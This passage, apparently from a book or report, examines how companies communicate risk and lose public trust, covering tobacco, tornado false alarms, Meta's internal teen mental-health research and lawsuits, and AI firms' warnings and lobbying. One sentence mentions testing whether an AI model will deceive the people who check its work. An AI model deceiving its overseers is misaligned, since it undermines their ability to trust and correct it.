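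One explanation is that tobacco companies have earned this suspicion. A smoker who remembers how the companies sold filtered and low-tar cigarettes would discount what they say about vaping. Teenagers who have never smoked have good reason to avoid vaping, however its risks compare with those of cigarettes.

The suspicion can also keep smokers on the more dangerous product. *Tobacco Harm Reduction as a Path to Restore Trust in Tobacco Control* (Antin, Hunt and Annechino, 2021) describes Californians who went back from vaping to cigarettes because they believed cigarettes were safer. The researchers mainly blame public health agencies, whose campaigns stress that no tobacco product is safe. That is true, but the campaigns don't explain which product is worse, and some participants kept smoking partly because official information avoided the comparison. People who later learn the difference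 may stop trusting the agencies.

This evidence comes from a commentary that draws on interviews, which can show that such reasoning happens but not how often, or how much of the mistaken belief comes from distrust of companies. Public health messages and news coverage probably contribute too, including reports of a 2019 US outbreak of lung injuries that investigators traced mainly to illicit cannabis cartridges.

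Antin and colleagues also cite focus groups in Connecticut in which smokers suspected that the government and the tobacco industry were running anti-smoking campaigns together. These smokers' distrust of the companies had spread to the people warning against the companies. The Food and Drug Administration can check tobacco companies' claims of lower harm, which partly gets around distrust of the companies, but only if smokers trust the regulator.

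### False alarms

Warnings can lose credibility too. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and can check within an hour or so whether each was right. The US National Weather Service calculates a *false alarm ratio*, the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado followed. The ratio was 74% in the five years before Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) wrote *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*.

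In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

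Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented. Issuing more warnings to miss fewer storms would therefore bring no overall benefit. Forecasters later raised the threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

Casualty records do not show whether people ignored a warning. Places with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model cannot account for all of them. Trainor and colleagues studied behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action.

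But those people did not perceive more false alarms than people in other counties did. They also had very different ideas of what a false alarm was, and the Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning turns out to be wrong. People may gradually become less responsive without keeping count, as they might with an oversensitive smoke detector. If not, something else about those counties explains the behaviour.

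Many earlier researchers found no "cry wolf" effect. Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not noticeably affect people's response. In the best-known, published in 1998, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricane evacuations in 1996 and concluded that an unnecessary evacuation did little to discourage people from leaving the next time. Some of the disagreement may come from the type of hazard. Hurricanes approach over days, and people can follow the track on television and see how narrowly a storm missed them, while a tornado warning gives them minutes and often no explanation afterwards. Some may also come from method, since several of these researchers asked people what they would do, which is a poor guide to what they do during a real warning.

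Even so, the Weather Service's warnings are much more useful than a false alarm ratio of 74% suggests. The critic in the earlier invented example was wrong just as often, but a listener learned very little from those warnings because they covered most products. The chance that a tornado will strike a given area in the next half hour is normally far below 1%, and a warning raises it to about 26%. Sheltering for half an hour takes little effort, so people should still do it even though most warnings are false alarms.

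### Companies that warn about their own products

Almost none of these researchers tested a company that admitted a danger in its own product. The sources were mostly statisticians, health agencies and weather forecasters, who don't lose money when the public is cautious. A company does lose money, so its admission ought to carry more weight, as in the earlier invented example of a company that declined to call a harmful product safe.

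The advantage disappears if listeners can see what the company gains from the warning. Philip Morris International now tells people that cigarettes are harmful and that it wants to replace them, while selling the replacements. Its statement about cigarettes is true, but it also advertises the replacements. AI developers also warn about their own products, and researchers have begun to test how people respond to warnings about AI.

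If honest information about a vaccine's side effects makes some people refuse it, honest information about a commercial product will probably do the same, and the company that provides it will lose customers to competitors that offer vague reassurance. A health agency can make up for the loss because the trust it keeps will help when it needs the public again. Company executives may have left long before their company benefits from honesty or suffers for overconfidence. Participants who heard the overconfident vaccine announcement learned the truth within minutes, while smokers waited more than forty years for Philip Morris to acknowledge the evidence on its website.

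Studies also measure trust too differently for researchers to transfer the numbers from one to another. Van der Bles's group asked about trust in a figure and its authors, Petersen's about trust in health authorities and Legg's about trust in an organisation's science. Nielsen, Ledderer and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust and mistrust of COVID-19 vaccines*, reviewed research on a single topic and still found that the word "trust" covered very different things.

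The storm research is the hardest to apply. A tornado either arrives or doesn't, so forecasters can count their false alarms. A company warning of a harm that might appear in twenty years may issue only a few such warnings, and for most of that time nobody can say whether they were false. If a warning leads a government or the company to take precautions that prevent the harm, people may remember it as a false alarm.

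## Social media: the "moral panic" reply and the internal research, 2017 to today

Ten years after the tobacco industry's "Frank Statement", the Surgeon General confirmed that smoking causes lung cancer. Social media companies have faced questions about teenagers' mental health for about as long, but researchers still disagree about the effects of social media. Teenagers who use it heavily tend to be somewhat more anxious and depressed than others, but nobody has established how much of the difference it causes. When Facebook, which owns Instagram and changed its name to Meta in 2021, said that science had not shown harm, it was describing a real dispute, but its own unpublished research pointed to harm.

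### What the companies told the public

In December 2017 two Facebook researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, wrote on the company's website that people who only scroll tend to feel worse afterwards. They cited an experiment in which students who read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students who posted or talked to friends on it. The company was admitting that Facebook could do harm, and it proposed that people use it more actively.

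Executives became less candid as criticism grew. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a House committee in March 2021 that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. Days later Nick Clegg, who ran the company's global affairs, argued in an essay called "You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango" that people shape their feeds through the friends they choose and the posts they click on, so they are partly responsible for what they see.

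In the Oregon surveys, people more readily tolerated risks they had chosen, which may be why Clegg's argument appealed to the company. But teenagers' choices also depend on what their peers do. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied more than 1,000 American college students and found that the average TikTok user wanted $59 to give up the app while other students stayed on it. The same students would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave.

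In September 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, compared social media to cars, saying that cars kill people but "create way more value in the world than they destroy." Advisers to the chemical industry had warned companies against such comparisons in 1988. Mosseri's critics quickly pointed out that governments require seat belts and driving tests.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has sued to block many state laws on children's use of social media, and compares them with earlier campaigns against comic books and video games. The Supreme Court listed similar campaigns in 2011, when it struck down a Californian law on violent video games. The psychologist Amy Orben, who studies these scares, cites an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas.

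These precedents are a good reason to demand evidence from critics, but comic-book publishers had not run their own experiments on what happened when children stopped reading comics.

Zuckerberg made the best-known version of the "not proven" argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024, when he said existing research had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health in young people. He cited a National Academies report from the previous month, in which a committee had reviewed the research and could not conclude that social media changes adolescents' health "at the population level". He did not mention that the committee had also described several ways social media can harm individual teenagers, or that it wanted companies to give researchers better access to their data. When a senator pressed him at the hearing, he turned to the parents of children who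 had died and apologised for what they had been through.

### The 2021 disclosures

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published extracts from internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left Facebook. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The figure came from a survey that asked teenagers which of a dozen problems they had experienced, and whether Instagram made those problems better or worse or had no effect. About 150 teenage girls reported body image problems, and 32% of them said Instagram made them worse. With so few people, the true share could easily be anywhere from 25% to 40%. The slide's headline was also wrong, since it should have referred to one in three of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

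Facebook pointed this out, and Pratiti Raychoudhury, its head of research, added that some of the other findings came from sessions with only 40 teenagers. On 11 of the 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The company then published two of the slide decks with notes that criticised its own researchers' wording.

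Raychoudhury's reading also had a weakness, because the survey measured what teenagers believed Instagram did to them, which may differ from what it did. A girl who is unhappy for other reasons might blame Instagram, or credit it, much as Nevadans who already opposed the repository blamed the advertisements. The survey could not show that Instagram harmed a third of these girls or helped the others.

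The disclosures were damaging more because of their timing than because of the numbers. In August 2021 two senators had asked Zuckerberg whether the company's research had found harm to children's mental health. The company replied without describing any of the findings, and said it kept its research confidential to encourage frank discussion. After the Journal's report, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children. Zuckerberg complained to investors about "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents", which was the "stirred up" form of the misperception claim. He also asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would set up a research programme. That was a fair question, because a company that never studies its product has no findings to leak, and punishing a company for what its researchers find may discourage others from looking.

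A second set of internal figures came from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant. In 2021 his team surveyed more than 200,000 users about their experiences in the previous seven days. According to a later lawsuit by state governments, more than a quarter had seen someone being bullied. The company publicly reported in 2021 that bullying accounted for about 5 of every 10,000 views of content on Instagram.

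Both figures can be right. If 5 posts in every 10,000 are bullying, someone who looks at 600 posts in a week will see 0.3 bullying posts on average. If chance alone decides who sees them, about 26% of people who look at that many posts will see at least one. Meta replied that the two figures measured different things, which is true, but it chose to publish the figure that made bullying look rare, not the one parents needed if they wanted to know whether their child would meet bullying on Instagram.

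### Project Mercury

The most important internal study became public in November 2025, when American school districts suing Meta and other companies filed unredacted documents in court. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook, in a study the company called Project Mercury. People who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

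Meta did not publish the result and ended the work. Internally, it said the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the answers. Some employees disagreed. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to the tobacco industry's conduct, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*.

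Meta denied the allegations and said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025) reports. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, described a problem that researchers call an *expectation effect*. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who do not know whether they have taken the drug or a dummy pill, people who give up Facebook know they have done so. If they believe Facebook is bad for them, they may feel better, or say they do, for that reason alone. According to LegalReader, Stone said the company had designed the study in stages to overcome this problem and stopped because the pilot failed to do so. He said the result "doesn’t show anything about the actual effect of using the platform."

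That is a real weakness, though Stone overstated it. Expectations might explain all, some or none of the improvement. Meta's researchers could have tried to find out, for example by asking people beforehand how they expected to feel and checking whether those who expected no benefit also improved. Inside the company, the misperception claim had become a way to explain away an experiment, on the grounds that journalists had told people Facebook made them unhappy, so their reports of feeling happier without it did not count.

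The school districts' lawyers went further, claiming that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew," as quoted by Fast Company. Reuters' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the filing contrasts the study with Meta's statement to Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A one-week study of Facebook could not have measured the harm to teenage girls on Instagram, so the statement may have been literally true. But a candid answer would have mentioned that Meta had tried to measure its products' effect on mental health and did not like the result.

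Meta resembled the tobacco companies more in its secrecy than in the evidence it held. The tobacco companies' chemists had dozens of studies, whereas Meta had one short experiment with a known flaw, and outside researchers were already publishing larger experiments.

### What researchers disagree about

In a large government survey, the share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media, which spread among teenagers over the same years, are a main cause. Many other things also changed over those years, including how readily teenagers describe themselves as depressed.

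Studies of individuals have found a much weaker link than this trend suggests. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Eating potatoes regularly had nearly as strong an association. If we split teenagers in half by technology use and again by well-being, a correlation of 0.06 would put about 52% of the heavier users in the unhappier half.

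Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that the analysis had combined social media with television and computer use, and girls with boys. For girls and social media they estimated a correlation closer to 0.2, which would put about 56% of heavier users in the unhappier half. Neither figure can show what causes what, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones.

Experiments get round that problem:

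| Researchers | What changed | Effect on mental health or mood, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published 2020 | Researchers paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 | Better by 0.09 |
| Allcott and colleagues, working with Meta, published 2025 | Users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election; others left for only one | Better by 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) |
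| Luca Braghieri and colleagues, published 2022 | Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006 | Worse by about 0.085 |

The 2020 election study alone had more than 35,000 participants, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations means that about 52% of people who left Facebook for six weeks felt better than a typical person who left for one week.

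The evidence from the colleges is the best reply to Stone's objection. In 2004 Facebook was new and popular and had almost no bad press, so students had no reason to expect it to make them unhappy. But Facebook was then a directory of classmates without a "like" button, and today's teenagers use very different products.

Effects this small would explain little of the rise in depression. If every girl's distress had increased by 0.06 to 0.09 of a standard deviation, the share above a fixed threshold for depression would have risen from 12% to 13% or 14%. A rise to 29% would take an increase of about 0.6, seven to ten times as large. Haidt replies that the experiments mostly involved adults, lasted weeks and took one person at a time off social media. A girl who leaves Instagram for a month still has friends who arrange their lives there, so, he argues, such an experiment cannot measure the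 effect of a whole generation joining.

Averages can also hide people who do badly. In the 2020 election study, an exploratory analysis found that the benefit of leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25. Orben and colleagues reported in 2022 that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for British girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. A Dutch group led by Ine Beyens surveyed 63 adolescents several times a day for a week. After scrolling, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The study was tiny, but if the 10% figure is roughly right, social media could harm a very large number of teenagers while barely changing average well-being.

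Reviewers have read this evidence in opposite ways. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed studies of a few days, when heavy users may feel withdrawal, with studies of several weeks, which more often showed a benefit. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has long studied teenagers' technology use, wrote in a *Nature* review of Haidt's book that researchers had looked for the large effects he suggests and found no effects, small effects or a mixture of the two.

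Two official American reviews in 2023 differed partly over whether harm or safety had to be proved. The National Academies committee that Zuckerberg later cited looked for proof of harm across the population and did not find it. The Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, asked whether the research showed that social media was safe enough for children, and concluded that it did not. He cited a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which those who used social media for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of poor mental health. In 2024 he called for warning labels like those on cigarettes.

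Zuckerberg's statement to the Senate therefore had better support than anything the tobacco companies said after 1964, but his claim that research "has not shown a causal link" was too strong. By January 2024, at least two good studies had found small causal effects in adults and college students. He could accurately have said that the average effect looked small, that some teenagers might be much more vulnerable, and that few experiments had tested teenagers.

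### Trust in the companies

The clearest fall in trust came after a reassurance about privacy. In 2018 Facebook's users learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested users' data for the 2016 American election. The share of users who thought Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018, according to the Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm.

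The effect of the 2021 disclosures on trust is harder to see. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, but the average for all the institutions Gallup asks about fell further, from 36% to 27%. The technology category also includes firms that do not run social networks, so it could hide a sharp fall in trust in Facebook. Pew Research Center recorded a bigger drop before the disclosures. The share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019.

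The share of American teenagers who told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in 2024. Only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. They may be underestimating the danger to themselves, as many smokers did, or repeating what adults say about their generation. Either way, they still use social media, and Meta's revenue reached $201 billion in 2025.

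### Age limits

In November 2024, while scientists still disagreed, Australia's parliament passed a law requiring the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. More than 140 academics and other experts had signed a letter opposing an age limit. The rule took effect in December 2025.

Early results are modest. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 people in a two-year study, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. But 81.5% still used a platform with or without an account, down from 85.9%. The platforms with significant falls in accounts were YouTube, Snapchat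 and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Some feared that children would turn to AI chatbots instead, but the regulator found no significant change in chatbot use, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026).

A separate study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. The law may therefore have prevented some increase that a before-and-after comparison would miss. But daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, and 15% to 19% of participants had used a fake account.

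The regulator blamed the companies for weak age checks and is investigating five platforms, which could face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Ministers have compared the ban with the minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*), presumably because some teenagers evade that as well. Meta says 1.5 million teenage accounts were affected in the first year. Nobody knows yet whether Australian teenagers are happier, and with so many still online, any improvement would be hard to attribute to the law. Even so, Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are working on similar laws.

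American states have also passed laws, but these must comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. When the Supreme Court struck down California's video game law in 2011, it objected that the state could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. The claim that harm is unproven is therefore a strong argument against a law that limits what teenagers may see. A federal judge struck down an Arkansas law on age checks and parental consent in March 2025. That August the Supreme Court let a similar Mississippi law take effect while the case continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it probably unconstitutional. Minnesota instead passed a law in 2025 requiring platforms to display mental health warnings.

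### Deception and harm in court

The companies' argument has done much worse in front of juries. In the first trial over social media addiction, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm, and awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused a new trial, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

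The jury did not have to decide whether social media had made a generation depressed or was the only cause of one woman's troubles. She won with a persuasive story about herself, although the evidence about everyone else was disputed, which is the reverse of a smoker's lawsuit.

New Mexico relied more heavily on what Meta had said. The state's consumer law punishes companies for misleading the public, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that a jury imposed the maximum in March, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. The jurors found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Meta said it had been clear about how hard it is to keep harmful content off its platforms.

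| New Mexico and Los Angeles cases, 2026 | What the case turned on | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles, March | Careless design that harmed one person | $6 million |
| New Mexico, March | Misleading the public and other breaches of consumer law | $375 million |
| New Mexico, August | Harm to the public (a "public nuisance") | $567 million |
| New Mexico, October | Misleading statements on privacy and other subjects | $25 billion |

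In the August ruling, the judge, rather than a jury, decided whether the platforms had harmed the state's young people. He called them a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), and ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he likened them to factories. He did not order Meta to change its algorithms, because he thought that could conflict with the First Amendment and the 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

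The October award followed a jury's finding that Facebook had misled users about how it handled their data, and had nothing to do with teenagers' mental health. The judge considered the deception intentional, Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Jurors counted almost 44 million violations, and at $5,000 each the penalty would have been $219 billion, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. The judge cut the amount to about $570 per violation. Meta called the suit a tax on speech and said it would win on appeal.

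The sums differ mainly because of how many violations the jurors counted, so they don't show that juries care sixty times as much about privacy as about children. The cases do show why it is so dangerous for a company to say one thing publicly and know another privately when the science is unsettled. A state can prove deception from the company's documents and public statements, without showing how much depression Instagram causes.

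The documents probably mattered in Kaley's case too. Half of her award was punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. But the jury also found against YouTube, which had no leak like Haugen's. That suggests evidence about design features such as autoplay influenced the jury independently, though the jurors saw internal documents from both companies.

Most of the other cases have ended without a verdict. In August 2026, just over a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The states' lawsuit had grown out of an investigation that followed the 2021 disclosures (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). About $12 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether Meta's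 rivals accept similar terms (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Spread over ten years, the guaranteed part is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and they will no longer see like counts. Meta may not make further misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will check its compliance. The states will probably have to keep the audit reports confidential, whereas the tobacco companies had to make their documents public.

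Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts remain. Lawyers had planned test trials to show what the rest might be worth, but the next two teenagers chosen either settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A trial of two more teenagers' claims was about to open in Los Angeles when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November.

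Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, thinks Snap settled because it was afraid of what its internal documents would show. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gave a different explanation in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). He thinks the companies have a decent defence, because it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person, but that the argument is too subtle to risk before a jury that dislikes them. The settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and both sides must value the remaining claims with only Kaley's verdict as a guide.

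## What AI companies and their allies have said about risk, 2019 to December 2026

In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame social media for its users' addictions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, sees this as the same call for more research that cigarette companies made after the Plaza Hotel meeting. He argues that companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) did something new by telling the public that their own product might one day wipe out civilisation.

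Others in the industry, along with investors and political allies, replied that the real problem was these warnings, which needlessly frightened people. Earlier industries had made this accusation against doctors, journalists and campaigners, but AI executives also make it against one another.

### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI was still a nonprofit in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program trained on about 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue it for several paragraphs in passable English. OpenAI said people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others or automate spam, so it released only a version less than a tenth of the full size.

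Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that outsiders could not check its warning without the full model. Over the next nine months OpenAI released progressively larger versions while it looked for signs of misuse. Two computer scientists who had studied at Brown University published their own copy that August, which limited what the delay could achieve. In November OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

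People who think AI companies exaggerate the risks have cited GPT-2 ever since. OpenAI's warning was mostly wrong about GPT-2 itself, but it has held up better as a forecast, since spammers and propagandists now use far stronger successors. OpenAI had also called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it might be making a mistake, but headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" left out that doubt. Dario Amodei, who helped lead OpenAI's research at the time, co-founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021 and is its chief executive.

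### The extinction statement and the "moral panic" essay

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed it, then announced his own AI company that July.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it, but nobody could check whether it was right.

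Two weeks earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate committee for a federal agency to license powerful models. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the strictest category of a planned AI law.

On 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen responded to warnings about AI with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies, and he sits on Meta's board. He wrote that AI had set off "a full-blown moral panic." He argued that fearing AI will decide to kill people is a category error, because a program has no goals of its own. He also asked what experiment could prove people who hold this fear wrong.

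He also borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers quietly supported them because a ban would make them rich. Andreessen compared worried researchers to the Baptists, though he added that some of them were paid to worry. In his version, the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a few large companies and shut out start-ups.

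Andreessen's demand for a test was fair, since the extinction statement contained nothing testable. But nobody can run an experiment on a catastrophe that has never happened. The Reactor Safety Study handled the same difficulty by estimating each step of an accident separately. AI researchers can do something similar by testing, for example, whether a model will deceive the people who check its work. Andreessen's own confident prediction that programs would never acquire dangerous goals was just as hard to test in 2023. He also stood to lose money if regulation hurt start-ups, which he left out of his list of motives.

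### The fight over California's safety bill

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature, which forced companies to take a position on a specific bill. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a scale that no publicly known model had then reached. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

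Most of the large companies opposed the bill, including some whose leaders had signed the extinction statement. OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should handle the safety of the most powerful models. Meta said it would discourage companies from giving their models away for others to modify. Investors called the dangers theoretical, and some warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people might misuse a model. Under the early text, developers faced criminal penalties only for knowingly lying to the state in sworn statements, and legislators later removed those penalties.

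Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

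Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the most expensive models, and smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI could consistently want federal rules and oppose state ones, because fifty different sets of rules would be a burden. But Congress was not close to passing a law, so by opposing state rules the company was in practice choosing to have no binding rules for the time being.

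### Donors, "doomers" and political advertising

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, bluntly claimed that others had stirred up mistaken public fears of AI. That October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it was scaring people to get rules that suited it. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

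*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the charge to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. By her count, a few rich donors had spent more than $1 billion on work on the risk that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Most of the donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. The largest was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks called the spending "propaganda money", but the total covered research on the risk as well as publicity, and some of the foundation's grants paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

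The industry's supporters were raising money too. In August 2025 they had founded Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir. Wilkins reports in *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers* that by the spring of 2026 it had raised more than $125 million to help candidates who opposed state regulation of AI. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own super PAC, and a group that Sacks supported planned to spend at least $100 million. Anthropic backed a committee on the other side that hoped to raise $75 million.

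Leading the Future's nonprofit arm announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Some of the super PAC's election advertisements did not mention AI. One attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law, because his former employer, Lonsdale's company Palantir, had worked for the immigration agency ICE.

The planners of the Nevada Initiative had to argue in public that nuclear waste was safe, and Nevadans did not believe them. A super PAC that attacks a candidate over immigration does not have to persuade anyone about AI, but its attacks may still make legislators reluctant to regulate AI, even if the public remains as worried as before.

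In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Someone who believes that a company is about to end the world may well think violence is justified, so people who issue such warnings have good reason to condemn violence clearly and often. Whether the warnings are true is a separate question, and Altman himself had signed a statement that listed AI alongside nuclear war as a risk.

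### The summer of 2026

By the middle of 2026, AI was unpopular enough in the United States that companies began to advertise the technology itself as well as their products. Meta ran a 60-second commercial with the line "the future is for everyone". Anthropic's commercial, as Wilkins (2026) describes it in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, told viewers there was "hope in hard questions". Wilkins thought both commercials had come too late. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, interpreted the Anthropic commercial as hinting at the end of humanity.

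In its 1998 British advertisements, Monsanto had also invited people to consider the other side. But Monsanto maintained that its products were safe, while Anthropic was advertising a product that its own chief executive called dangerous.

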